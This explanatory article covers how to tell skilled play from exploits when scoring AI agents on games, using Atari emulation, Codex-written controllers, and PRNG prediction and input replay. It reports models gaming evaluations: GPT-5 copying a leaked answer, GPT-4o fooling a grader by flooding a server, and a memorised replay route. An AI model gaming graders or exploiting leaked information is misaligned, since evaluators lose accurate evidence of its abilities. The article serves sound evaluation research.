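# Scoring AI agents on games: how to tell skilled play from exploiting the game's code or random numbers

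## What is a game score supposed to show about an AI agent?

Researchers test AI agents on video games because a game comes with rules, a level of difficulty and a running score. Here, an AI agent is a system that receives information about the game and chooses actions until the game ends. Agents can reach the same final score in different ways. One might watch the screen and play well, while another reads the game's memory, repeats a list of button presses that worked last time, or predicts the game's "random" events. To draw conclusions about an agent from its score, readers need to know how the agent got it and which methods the evaluator wanted to reward.

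### Playing through an emulator

Much of this testing uses old console games, which run on modern computers inside an emulator, software that imitates the console. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built such a set-up around the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The game's program and fixed data are stored on the cartridge in ROM (read-only memory), typically 2 to 4 kilobytes. Everything that changes during play, such as positions and lives, has to fit into the console's RAM (working memory), which holds 128 bytes, a figure also given in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). The game draws a frame, a still picture 160 pixels wide and 210 high, sixty times a second. The joystick has three positions along each of two axes, plus one button, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible actions.

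At each step, the emulator sends the agent the latest frame, the contents of RAM, or both. The agent picks one of the 18 actions, the emulator advances the game, and the surrounding software usually takes the change in score as the reward. Bellemare and colleagues let their agents act every fifth frame, or twelve times per second of game time. The emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, so an hour of play can take as little as 36 seconds. It can also save the complete state of the game and return to it later, which players on the original console could not do.

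An agent's *policy* is the rule or program that chooses its next action from what it has observed. A policy is *closed-loop* if it uses each new observation to choose the next action, and *open-loop* if it carries out a fixed list of actions whatever happens on the screen.

If the agent is a language model, it also needs a *harness*: software that supplies its observations, tools and memory and carries out the actions it chooses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the harness and the model together. Changing the harness can change the score a lot. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with another. The second harness used OpenAI's own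 features for managing what the model remembers between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports the two results separately because the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions".

A game usually has to compute its chance events. It does this with a *pseudorandom number generator* (PRNG), a formula that produces random-looking numbers, each fully determined by the generator's internal state. For example, a simple PRNG could take the current number, multiply it by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, this gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5. The list looks random, but anyone who uses the same starting value, called the *seed*, gets the same list. Games use bigger formulas, and many advance the generator with every frame or button press, so the result seems like luck to a human player. But an emulator that starts from the same saved state and receives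 the same buttons on the same frames produces the same result every time.

### Three ways of taking part

"The model played the game" can describe three different activities. In the most familiar, the agent plays live, looking at the current frame and choosing the next button press or short burst of presses. Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues tested language models this way in *SPEEDRUNBENCH*, where the goal is to finish games in as few frames as possible. Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames to win the first badge in *Pokémon Blue*, GPT-5.6 Sol needed 283,474, and the human record is about 40,435. Live play also tests perception, since a model that misreads the screen can walk into a wall.

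Alternatively, the model can write a program that plays the game. Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had language models write and refine Atari policies as Python code that takes the current observation and returns a game action. Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, had a coding agent do something similar. The finished program may react to every frame while the model that wrote it makes no moves in the scored game. The score therefore reflects both how well the program plays and how good the model is at writing and debugging such programs.

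In the remaining arrangement, the agent edits a complete list of inputs between replays. It submits a button press for every frame from reset to goal, the emulator replays the list, and the agent learns on which frame it reached the goal, or that it failed. It then changes the list and tries again, keeping the fastest version so far. The agent doesn't need to see the game or react quickly. Human hobbyists do much the same when they make a *tool-assisted run*, a playthrough built with saved states and frame-by-frame input rather than performed live. This method depends on the game being deterministic. Fujinuma and colleagues treat a game as a system in which, from a fixed power-on state, the sequence of actions fully determines the run.

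An agent's result depends heavily on what the evaluator supplies at the start. On one level of *SuperTux*, an open-source platform game, Fujinuma and colleagues gave agents a working run of 9,498 frames to improve. DeepSeek-V4-Pro shortened it to 9,428 frames, but when asked to build a run from nothing, it reached the goal in 1,844. All eight agents that could finish the level unaided did better without the supplied run, apparently because agents that received it mostly made small improvements to its slow route. Three other agents could not finish without the supplied run, so they got a score only when they had it. (The benchmark's term for the supplied run is "seed", which is unrelated to the seed of a PRNG.)

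### What the number is evidence of

An agent can score well without playing well, even when nobody is trying to exploit the game. In their 2012 Atari experiments, Bellemare and colleagues compared learning agents with some deliberately simple ones. In *Tennis*, *Double Dunk* and *Journey Escape*, the best policy was to do nothing, because losing a point counts against the agent and an agent that doesn't play never loses one.

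In the same experiments, the best learning agent averaged 987 points in *Asterix*, a human beginner 620, and a search method 290,700. Before each move, the search method used the emulator to try out many possible futures from the current state, which took roughly 15 seconds of computing per choice. Its score is a real achievement in search, since looking ahead just one second by brute force would take about 10^75 simulation steps. But the method had a perfect working copy of the game, so it could check how each gamble would turn out before taking it. Its score therefore doesn't show that it is three hundred times better at *Asterix* than the learning agent in the sense in which one person is better than another.

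The issue here is what psychologists call construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the term to AI, defining it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark targets. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines results from 56 benchmarks. If two tests both measure reasoning, they should rank models more similarly than a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge do, but they didn't. Neither study is specifically about games, which have the advantage of exact scoring, but an exact score shows only how many points the agent got.

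A game score is evidence about an agent only when it comes with a statement of the *intended skill*, the ability that the score is meant to measure. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the intended skill is learning from experience, so the models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game, repeatedly to see whether they improve. A brilliant first game would be almost irrelevant. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC-AGI-3 counts actions against a human baseline because completing an environment does not show how efficiently the agent learned to solve it.

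The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments, asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they develop or run the test. Games add another reason to do this. An *exploit* is a way of raising the score without using the intended skill, so evaluators can't identify one until they have named the skill. Suppose an agent takes apart the ROM and finds out exactly when each enemy will appear. That is the intended skill in a test of reverse engineering, but an exploit in a test of playing from the screen. An evaluator who names the skill only after seeing the run could classify it as either.

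### Cheating, as CAISI defines it

The most useful definition of the problem comes from CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is the AI evaluation centre at the US standards agency NIST. CAISI searched the records of its own past tests for cheating, mostly in programming and computer security. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". A model can cheat in this sense without breaking any written rule and without knowing that it has done anything odd. As CAISI explains in *AI models can cheat on evaluations*, it is the evaluator's intent that counts for measurement. (The UK's AI Security Institute draws the line at the task's scope and rules in *Cheating behaviour in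 frontier model evaluations*, so an evaluator who left both vague would have a harder time applying its definition.)

CAISI sorts the cases into two categories. In *solution contamination*, the agent gets information that the evaluator didn't intend it to have and that wouldn't be available in the realistic setting the test imitates. During a hacking challenge, for example, GPT-5 found a write-up online and copied the secret answer from it. In *grader gaming*, the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without solving the task. One security task asked for an attack that used a specific software flaw to make a server hang. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and passed because the grader checked only whether the server responded. At least 4.8% of CAISI's logs on that benchmark contained a success of this kind.

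Both categories also apply to games. An agent contaminates its solution if it downloads the input list of a record run, and it games the grader if it writes a huge number into the RAM where the game stores its score.

CAISI's definition also makes evaluators responsible for stating the rules. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that task instructions include every rule evaluators intend to enforce, and no others. CAISI's own earlier instructions left out some rules and prohibited some research that its staff considered legitimate.

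### Four agents with the same score

In an invented falling-block game, pieces of seven shapes drop one at a time into a well, and a full row vanishes and earns points. A pseudorandom number generator (PRNG) picks each piece, and the screen shows the falling piece but nothing about later ones. The evaluator has announced that the game is meant to test how well an agent places pieces from the screen, without knowing what comes next. Four agents each play one game and finish with 100,000 points.

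The first agent reacts to the screen. It finds the outline of the stack in each frame, chooses a spot for the piece and steers it there. Its score is the evidence of skilled play that the evaluator wanted, but a score from a single game is weaker evidence than it seems, because the random seed may have produced an easy run of pieces. If the emulator paused while the agent was thinking, the score also doesn't show whether the agent could have kept up at normal speed.

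The second agent reads RAM, which gives it the stack as a grid of numbers, so it never has to recognise anything in a picture. It still has to decide where pieces go, so its 100,000 points are decent evidence that it places pieces well, but not that it can read the screen. Under the announced skill this counts as an exploit, but a fairly mild one, and an evaluator interested only in placement could reasonably have allowed it. Reading RAM also doesn't guarantee better play. Among the learning agents of Bellemare and colleagues, the one that read memory scored 44 in *Boxing*, against 16 for the best screen-reader, but only 304 in *Zaxxon*, where a screen-reader got 3,365. A bigger concern for the evaluator is that RAM can hold facts the screen never shows, such as the current state of the PRNG, which an agent could use to work out the next piece.

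The third agent replays a stored list of inputs without using what is on the screen. It presses left on frame 212 because the list has "left" at frame 212. The run shows that the list works for this seed. It also shows the agent's patience and skill at search if the agent built the list over thousands of replays, but not if it downloaded the list. With a different seed, other pieces would fall, and the same inputs would soon pile them up. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) introduced another disturbance, *sticky actions*, in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A fixed list can't adjust when this happens.

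The fourth agent watches the screen, as the first does, but after a number of pieces it has worked out the internal state of the PRNG and can predict every piece to come. (It could also practise *luck manipulation*, delaying a button press by a few frames so that the generator produces the piece it needs.) It may place pieces quite well, but its score mixes placement with foresight. Suppose the next piece is equally likely to be a long bar or a square. Leaving a gap open earns 800 points if the bar comes and nothing otherwise, while closing the gap earns 300 either way. A player who can't predict the piece should leave the gap open, for an average of 400. A player who can predict it leaves the gap open for the bar and closes it for the square, for an average of (800 + 300) / 2 = 550. The extra 150 points come from prediction, and over a whole game such points could raise a mediocre stacker's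 score to the first agent's level.

The evaluator had in mind a *non-anticipating policy*, one whose actions depend only on what the agent has observed and carry no information about future random events. The fourth agent also uses only pieces it has already seen, so it meets the first condition, but it fails the second because when a PRNG generates the pieces, past pieces can reveal future ones.

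That is also why CAISI's categories fit this agent badly, although the definition itself fits it well. The implementation differs from what the evaluator intended: the agent was meant to play without knowing which pieces come next, and the evaluator assumed the pieces were random, but the game picks them with a formula. Solution contamination fits badly because the agent found no leaked solution. It read no forbidden file and looked nothing up, but inferred the upcoming pieces from the pieces any player sees. One could stretch the category to cover information that an agent derives for itself, and the stretch would be small if the agent had read the generator's state from RAM. Grader gaming fits no better, because the agent really did fill and clear the rows, and the score counter is correct.

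## What does a solution built on seeing, planning and control look like?

In the falling-block example, only the first agent earned its points the way the evaluator intended. Some of the best-documented real programs of that kind come from Jiayi Weng's *Learning Beyond Gradients*, a blog post from May 2026. Weng maintains EnvPool, a software package that runs game environments, and wanted a lightweight way to check that its games behaved correctly. Game-playing AIs are usually neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that training adjusts gradually, and running one for every check took too many resources. So Weng asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write ordinary programs that play the games. Codex used the model gpt-5.4 and trained no network.

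Weng first asked Codex only to write a strategy that solves *Breakout*, and the result was mediocre. Weng then asked it to find out what each action does, write code that locates the objects, play full games, log every trial, study replays of the failures, revise the program and check that it could still do what it did before. Weng calls this process *heuristic learning*, where a heuristic is a hand-written rule. In *EvoPolicyGym*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around Weng's idea and found the word "heuristic" hard to define, because such programs also contain tuned numbers and can contain learned parts.

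The quality of the program depends heavily on the feedback the model gets. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a language model revise a program that plays *Pong*. When the model received only the rewards from short stretches of play, its best program scored 7. When it also received the result of a full game and a few words of advice, its best program reached the maximum of 21. No single setup seems to work best for every game, though. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) compared revising the program after a single step of play and after a longer stretch. The longer stretch worked better in four Atari games and the single step in four others. So a good program reflects both the model and its feedback loop, much as an agent's score reflects both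 the model and its harness.

### *Breakout*, from 387 points to 864

In *Breakout*, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Clearing the first wall brings the score to 432, and clearing the second brings it to the maximum of 864.

Codex first found the colours of the paddle, ball and bricks in the picture, then searched the console's 128 bytes of RAM for those that changed in step with these objects. After 9,532 steps of play, it had also worked out that action 2 moves the paddle right and action 3 left. Its first real player scored 99.

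The core of the program predicts where the ball will land. Suppose the side walls are at 0 and 140, and the paddle moves along a line 180 pixels from the top. The ball is 120 pixels from the left and 100 from the top, moving 3 pixels right and 2 down per step. It will reach the paddle's line in (180 − 100) / 2 = 40 steps. Without walls, it would then be at 120 + 3 × 40 = 240, which is 100 pixels past the right wall. Because it bounces, it travels those 100 pixels back to the left instead and lands at 140 − 100 = 40. The paddle should therefore go to the left of the screen, even though the ball is on the right and still moving right. A program that just followed the ball would start by moving the paddle the wrong way.

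Once this prediction worked, the score reached 387 and stuck there. The program returned the ball so reliably that the ball settled into a repeating path, never lost and never hitting a new brick. The log is consistent with this, since the step count rises by exactly 27,000, the limit for one game, between the 99-point and 387-point entries. Codex looked at the video and the last few dozen steps and concluded that the program needed to disturb the ball's path.

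The rise from 387 to 507 came from breaking the loop. If 1,024 steps pass without a point, the program aims the paddle 12 pixels to one side of the predicted landing point, then 12 to the other, then 6 to each side, changing the offset every 256 steps. The ball hits a different part of the paddle and leaves at a different angle, which takes it out of the loop.

The program next failed on fast balls that were already low. It aimed too far ahead of them, and the paddle drifted past. Codex added a special case for these balls, in which the paddle heads for where the ball will be three steps later. In the published settings, the earlier versions aimed six steps ahead for them. This change raised the score from 507 to 839, the biggest rise of the series.

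The last 25 points took more attempts. Codex tried several adjustments that did nothing before it found that, with only a few bricks left, the sideways offset it had added to break loops was pulling the paddle away from the ball at the last moment. After the first wall, the program now phases out the offset as the ball comes down. The full offset applies when the ball is eight or more steps away, half of it at four steps, and none on contact. Codex also corrected for a one-step delay between pressing a direction and the paddle moving, which shifts the paddle's estimated position by 2 pixels late in the game. The finished program scored 864 in each of three games.

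Weng published the commands for each stage, so most of these explanations can be tested. The commands for 387, 507 and 839 differ by one mechanism each, so anyone can switch off the loop breaker or the fast-ball rule and see the score fall. The command for 864, however, switches on three late-game settings at once, including a brick-balance rule that Weng doesn't credit with the gain, and raises the limit on game length from 27,000 to 108,000 steps. The late release may well explain the last 25 points, but the commands don't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

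An earlier *Breakout* program by Kuang and colleagues also predicted the ball's path, and the model that wrote it worked out the position of the right-hand wall from the way the ball bounced. The program scored 353, above the human baseline of 30.47 but too low to have cleared the first wall of bricks. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of improvement in *Pong*. Its program first steered the paddle towards the ball's current height, kept arriving late and scored −8. The language model then changed the target to the ball's predicted height five steps later and cut the tolerated error from 8 pixels to 4. The program scored +18 in the next game.

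### Moving the controller from RAM to the picture

Up to this point, the program read the game's RAM. Codex then replaced the memory-reading code with code that finds the paddle, ball and bricks by colour in the picture, and kept the rest of the controller. The image version scored 310, then 428. It scored 864 after Codex applied the late-game release of the offset throughout the game. The switch from RAM to images took seven games, or 14,504 steps.

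Codex used the 14,504 steps to transfer a known solution to a new input, and *Learning Beyond Gradients* warns against reading that number as the steps needed to learn *Breakout* from pixels. When Codex started on the image version, it already had the landing prediction, the loop breaker and the late release, all found with RAM. The RAM version had used 43,303 steps just to reach 387.

The transfer still suggests that the controller didn't depend on hidden information. If it had relied on a byte in RAM with no counterpart on the screen, it would have failed when Codex removed access to RAM. Instead, it reached the maximum score again after some retuning, which was probably needed because positions measured from an image differ slightly from those in memory.

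### Reacting to the screen in *Doom*

*Breakout* is easy to read from images because it has flat colours and a fixed camera. VizDoom, a test environment built on the 1990s shooting game *Doom*, shows the world in first person, so everything on the screen shifts when the player turns. Codex wrote programs for two VizDoom tasks, and these programs also use no neural network.

The simpler task is to collect a medical kit at the right moment. Weng first let the program read information about objects directly from the game, to see how well the behaviour could work, and it scored about 1.01. The version that used only the screen and the player's health averaged 0.944 over ten seeds. It therefore kept most of the performance without the extra information, but its worst seed scored only 0.29.

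In the harder task, a battle, the program attacks when a monster is visible, looks for supplies when health or ammunition runs low, and explores when there is nothing to shoot at. It finds enemies and supplies by colour, and uses the share of dark pixels to tell walls from doorways. Early versions also used the map, information about objects, and branches written for particular seeds. Those branches would have been the *Doom* equivalent of a memorised list, because the program could have recognised which game it was in and repeated whatever had worked there before. The final version uses none of these. Over ten seeds it averaged 557 points, with scores ranging from 440 to 715.

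This is good evidence of visual reactivity, with some reservations. The program reads some public game variables, which are available to any agent in the environment. Health and ammunition appear on a *Doom* player's screen, but a running count of damage dealt normally doesn't. Codex improved the program by running ten seeds at a time and looking at what went wrong, so the ten reported scores may come from those same seeds. Weng gives no human or neural-network score for the battle task, so the score of 557 shows that the program can cope with ten different games, but not how good it is.

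Programs can also read much messier pictures than these. *Pixel Code Policy* (2026) tested image-reading programs on 50 simulated robot tasks, such as ranking coloured blocks and handing a block from one arm to the other. The programs were written from 50 demonstrations per task and had a higher overall success rate than every neural policy in the comparison. They beat the strong π0.5 model on 28 tasks and tied with it on four.

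### Planning a walk for a four-legged body

Ant is a task in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agent controls eight joints of a four-legged body and earns reward mainly for moving forward. It receives the joint angles and speeds as numbers, so it doesn't have to interpret images. The hard part is keeping the body from tripping, twisting and veering off course.

Codex started with a rhythmic gait in which each leg follows a repeating wave, with the left and right legs in opposite phase, and a simple controller pushes every joint towards its target angle. This averaged about 2,292 points over five seeds. Steering corrections and a more detailed wave raised the average to 3,162, after which further tuning didn't help.

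So Codex added planning. At every step the program tries out dozens of small corrections to the rhythm in its own copy of the simulator, looking a few steps ahead. It picks the sequence with the best outcome, carries out only the first action, observes the body again and makes a new plan. Engineers call this model predictive control. The rhythm still does most of the walking, and the planner only adjusts it. These are the main stages in the log of *Learning Beyond Gradients*:

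| Change | Score | Real steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythmic gait | 2,291.9 | 5,000 |
| Steering feedback, retuned settings | 2,857.9 | 20,000 |
| More detailed leg rhythm | 3,162.0 | 50,000 |
| Look-ahead of 6 steps, 32 candidate plans | 3,635.5 | 62,000 |
| Look-ahead of 8 steps, 48 candidate plans | 3,964.7 | 67,000 |
| Previous plan reused as a starting point | 5,165.2 | 85,000 |
| Faster gait, larger corrections | 5,759.4 | 95,000 |
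| Gait adapts to speed | 6,146.2 | 106,300 |

The last figure slightly overstates the program's performance because it comes from a single episode, meaning one complete run of the task. When Weng ran the final version on five seeds, the mean score was 6,005.5, the lowest 5,776.8 and the highest 6,146.2. The step counts also exclude the steps simulated during planning. With 48 candidate plans of 8 steps each, the program simulates 48 × 8 = 384 steps for every real one, or 384,000 over an episode of 1,000 steps. That is more than three times the total number of real steps in the log. The comparison with neural networks, which often need millions of steps, therefore holds only if simulated steps aren't counted.

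A high score in Ant does not always mean the agent walked, since the task also gives a small reward at every step for staying upright, about 1,000 points over a full episode. Ahmed and colleagues warn that a controller can get a good return on tasks of this type while hardly moving. Their program for Humanoid, a two-legged relative of Ant, scored 473 and finished slightly behind where it started. On Ant, their program scored 1,004, and three of the four agents that Wang and colleagues tested scored between 983 and 990, all suspiciously close to the reward for standing still. Staying upright can account for only about 1,000 of the 6,000 points that Weng's program scored, so the rest has to come from moving forward.

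Codex also combined a rhythm with planning for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner seen from the side. That program averaged 11,836.7 over five seeds, with scores ranging only from 11,735.0 to 12,041.2. HalfCheetah gives no reward for staying upright, so none of these points came from that.

### The 342 Atari runs

*Breakout* and Ant were selected as successful examples, so Weng also tested the method on a standard set of 57 Atari games. For each game, Codex worked three times from the picture and three times with access to RAM, for a total of 342 separate runs. Every run started from the same prompt, and no human gave hints. Each had a budget of 20 million frames, and every step in the game counted towards it, including those used for testing and debugging.

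The prompt also instructed Codex, "Do not read environment source, tests, ROM details, or hidden state," with an explicit exception for memory contents in the RAM runs. The ban rules out the most direct exploits, but it is only an instruction, and Weng reports no check that Codex followed it in all 342 runs. The prompt also fixed the game settings and turned sticky actions off, which made memorised play possible. At least one run used a stored route to score 400 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

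Weng compares games by their human-normalised score, which is normally (agent − random play) / (human − random play). A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches the human baseline. The table gives the median over the 57 games. Its last row shows two versions of PPO, a standard method for training a neural network by trial and error.

| Player | About 1 million steps | About 10 million steps |
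|---|---|---|
| Codex programs, picture | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Codex programs, RAM | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO, two versions | clearly lower | 0.88 and 0.92 |

The programs were ahead early on, but PPO had overtaken them by 10 million steps. Using the better input for each game, the programs' median at the end is 0.83, against 0.80 and 0.98 for the two versions of PPO. Using the best run for each game raises the programs' median to 1.18, but part of that is luck, since the best of six attempts will look better than a typical one.

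Surprisingly, Codex did better with the picture than with RAM, probably because a ball is easy to recognise on the screen, whereas memory comes as 128 unlabelled numbers that Codex had to interpret without looking at the ROM. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) describes a similar result from using Weng's method to control simulated fluids. When the agent was given measurements of the whole flow instead of a few sensors, its best controller did worse, −0.333 against −0.124. The researchers suggest that the extra information gave the agent more possibilities to search through. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the score alone which kind of access an agent had.

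The programs did relatively well in *Asterix*, *Centipede*, *Skiing* and *Tennis*, but PPO was far better in *Atlantis*, *Video Pinball* and *Road Runner*. A strong score in *Tennis* might come from a program that has learned not to play, because doing nothing can score higher than playing.

### The marks of a skilled solution

The programs in these examples have four features that distinguish them from a memorised list or a lucky run.

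A skilled solution responds to the current state of the game. Weng's published code for *Breakout* does this by computing each move from the ball's latest position and speed. The *Doom* and Ant programs also respond to the current state. Weng didn't disturb the games during play to see how well the programs recover. Competition against other players provides some of that disturbance, since opponents do unexpected things. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents use Weng's method to write programs for 12 competitive games, and ranked these against 1,920 programs from past student competitions. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5 working in Claude Code, came first in six of the games. A fixed list of moves would have had little chance against so many different opponents.

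Such a solution also has a mechanism that someone can state and test by removing it. One example is "nudge the ball onto a new path if nothing has happened for 1,024 steps". Without it, the score falls from 507 to 387, and this kind of test is Weng's strongest evidence. Garnier and colleagues did the same more systematically with a program that reduces drag in a turbulent channel. They removed its parts one by one, and every removal made the result worse. Removing the step that compares each measurement with the average along the wall eliminated almost all of the score. An exploit can also have a mechanism, such as "wait until the generator is about to produce a long bar", so having one doesn't guarantee skill. But once the mechanism is stated, the evaluator can compare it with the intended skill.

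The solution should work across seeds, and this is the least certain of the four for *Breakout*. Weng reports 864 in three games out of three, and the published command runs one game on seed 0. Since 864 is the maximum, we can't tell from these results whether the program won comfortably or only just. Three games are also very few, and with sticky actions off they may have been quite similar. The evidence is better for *Doom*, with ten seeds, and for Ant and HalfCheetah, with five each. Weng doesn't say that Codex had never practised on any of these seeds, and acknowledges that such programs can overfit to particular seeds.

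The later benchmarks are stricter about this. After each agent has practised for 128 episodes, Wang and colleagues use 16 hidden cases to choose its best program and 32 others to score it. In a two-legged walking task, GPT-5.5's best program scored 271 on the cases used to choose it and 249 on the new ones. In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write programs to play hundreds of web games. They accept a program for a task only if it has succeeded at least twice, and then rerun it from new seeds to collect more play.

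Changing the game itself is a more informative test than running more seeds, since a program fitted to the details of one game should fail when those details change. Ahmed and colleagues took three programs written for ordinary *Flappy Bird*, in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, and tried them under eight changes to the game. Without adjustment, all three survived the full 20,000 steps under stronger gravity, air resistance, gravity that increased during the game, and narrower gaps. Adjusting only the numbers in the programs was enough in some of the other cases, but upward gravity required a different program. Failing such a test doesn't prove that the original play was unskilled. A controller that Garnier and colleagues developed for one flow scored −0.618 when they moved it unchanged to a faster one, but recovered to 0.243 after a limited further search.

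The last mark is that the solution still works when its input changes, as the *Breakout* controller did when Codex moved it from RAM to the picture. This test separates the form of the information from its content. Jiang and colleagues make the same separation in advance. Their programs receive the positions of objects as numbers, which are more convenient than a picture, but only for things that a person could see or infer from the screen, so a face-down card stays hidden. Weng's transfer shows this mark in *Breakout*, and the medical-kit task in *Doom* gives it some support. In the 342 runs, Codex wrote its picture programs and its RAM programs separately, so the similar scores show that both inputs can work, but not that any one program could have switched between them.

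### Does superhuman precision disqualify a program?

The *Breakout* program corrects its paddle by 2 pixels and never gets tired or distracted. No human plays like that, so its 864 points, against a human baseline of about 30, might reflect skill or just precise, consistent control.

Whether precision should count toward the score depends on the skill being measured. If the score is meant to measure prediction and control, precision is part of that skill, and there is no reason to penalize a program for it. If the score is meant to compare the program's strategy with a person's, precision distorts the comparison, and the evaluator has to limit how fast and how finely the program can act. In both cases, the program still has to work out where the ball is going, so its precision isn't an exploit in the way that reading a hidden variable is.

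Precision also explains only part of the score. At 387 points the *Breakout* program was already returning the ball almost perfectly, but nothing prompted it to send the ball somewhere new. The competition run by Yang and colleagues removes the advantage of precision, because the human entries are also programs and react just as quickly. The gains there came from better decisions. In *Dorado*, a game about mining gold and recruiting heroes, an agent using the model GLM-5.3 raised its program from 41st place to 2nd. It first stopped sending several miners to the same mine, where their yields didn't add together, and later concentrated its upgrades on two heroes, which alone moved it from 14th to 3rd.

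### Does simulated look-ahead?

Look-ahead is a harder case, and evaluators disagree about it. Ahmed and colleagues told their model to write programs with no search and no simulation. Garnier and colleagues count a controller as invalid if it clones the environment to look ahead. Weng's Ant program, which plans in a local copy of the simulator, would probably fail under that rule. Garnier and colleagues set this rule because they wanted a fair comparison, in which the coding agent and the neural networks got the same number of simulated steps. A program with its own copy of the simulator can run any number of extra steps.

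That is a good reason to ban look-ahead from a comparison of learning efficiency, but it doesn't show that Weng's program lacks skill. Planning a few steps ahead is a large part of what people mean by skill, and a program with a perfect simulator still has to do the planning. Ahmed and colleagues cite a planner that had the true simulator and scored only 893 on HalfCheetah. Their own program, with no look-ahead, scored 3,959. Weng's, which had both a good gait and look-ahead, scored 11,837. The three scores come from different projects, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the planner needed a sensible gait to adjust.

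The more important question is whether the simulation reveals chance events that haven't happened yet. In Ant, chance affects only the body's starting position and speed. Everything after that follows from physics and the program's own actions, so looking eight steps ahead reveals no future luck, and the policy remains non-anticipating. In the falling-block game, the same technique would reveal exactly which pieces were coming if the program used a full copy of the game. A program could still plan with its own model that drew the next piece at random, as a good human player does in effect.

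Even in Ant, someone had to supply the simulator. Codex had the physics engine and a file describing the body, and didn't discover how the body responds to its joints by watching it move. The 6,000 points are therefore good evidence that Codex can build a controller and a planner around a known model, but much weaker evidence that it could have learned the model itself.

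## How can an agent break a game's randomness?

Unlike Ant, most video games involve chance throughout. It determines how much damage an attack does, the order of pieces and whether a monster hits, so a player who knew the results in advance would have a big advantage.

An agent can get that advantage in two ways. It can replay inputs that worked before, without knowing that a PRNG exists, as long as the game starts from the same state with the same seed. Or it can work out the PRNG's internal state and calculate what comes next, even in a game it has never played. A measure that stops one method may therefore not stop the other.

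### Replaying a game that never changes

In almost every Atari game, replaying the same list of inputs produces the same score. Machado and colleagues explain that the original console had no source of entropy, meaning no physical unpredictability from which a game could draw random numbers. The emulator also starts each of these games from the same state.

The stored route in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which one of Weng's 342 runs produced, depends on this. The game is notoriously hard for learning programs because the character has to climb, jump and dodge to reach a key before it scores anything. In a separate, earlier attempt, Codex searched through the game's states and cut the distance to the key from 72 to 28 without scoring a point. The later run, which worked from the picture, reached 400 points with a sequence of 86 *macro-actions*, short bursts of inputs that the program carries out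 as a unit. The sequence takes 1,769 steps on seed 10001, or just under half a minute of play at one frame per step.

*Learning Beyond Gradients* calls the route "basically open-loop" and warns readers not to take it for a general *Montezuma* policy. Codex doesn't seem to have broken a rule to find it, since the prompt didn't ban memorising. The 400 points are evidence that Codex can find a route and repair it over many attempts, which is not easy in this game. They show very little about whether the finished program can play, since it would press roughly the same buttons whatever appeared on the screen.

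Machado and colleagues had studied this weakness in 2017 with a program called the *Brute*, which some of them had designed to exploit it. The Brute stores every sequence of actions and observations from its past games as a branching tree, without representing objects such as enemies or balls. Since the same actions always lead to the same result, it needs to try each branch only once to learn its value. It works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best sequence so far, then plays that sequence, occasionally inserting a random action to look for a better sequence.

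Though crude, the Brute beat two respected learning methods in *Asterix* and *Space Invaders* after 50 million frames, but it lost to both in three other games. In an earlier comparison under different rules, it beat the best learning method in 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as the remedy. In their tests, the emulator repeated its last action with probability 0.25 at every step, so a new button press took effect at once 75% of the time, one step late 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75% of the time, and two or more steps late 6.25% of the time. A player who watches the screen can easily correct for the delays.

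A stored list of inputs can't adjust to delays, and they add up. If each of the 86 macro-actions in the *Montezuma* route starts with a change of button, the chance that all 86 changes happen on the intended frame is 0.75^86, or about one in 56 billion. Many delays of a frame or two would do no harm, so the route's real chance of success is higher. But one late jump can end in a fall, and then every later input is wrong.

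The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns from the picture. Each score is an average over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Brute, fixed game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, fixed game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
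| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score in *Asterix* and 90% in *Space Invaders*, while DQN's scores changed by 11% at most.

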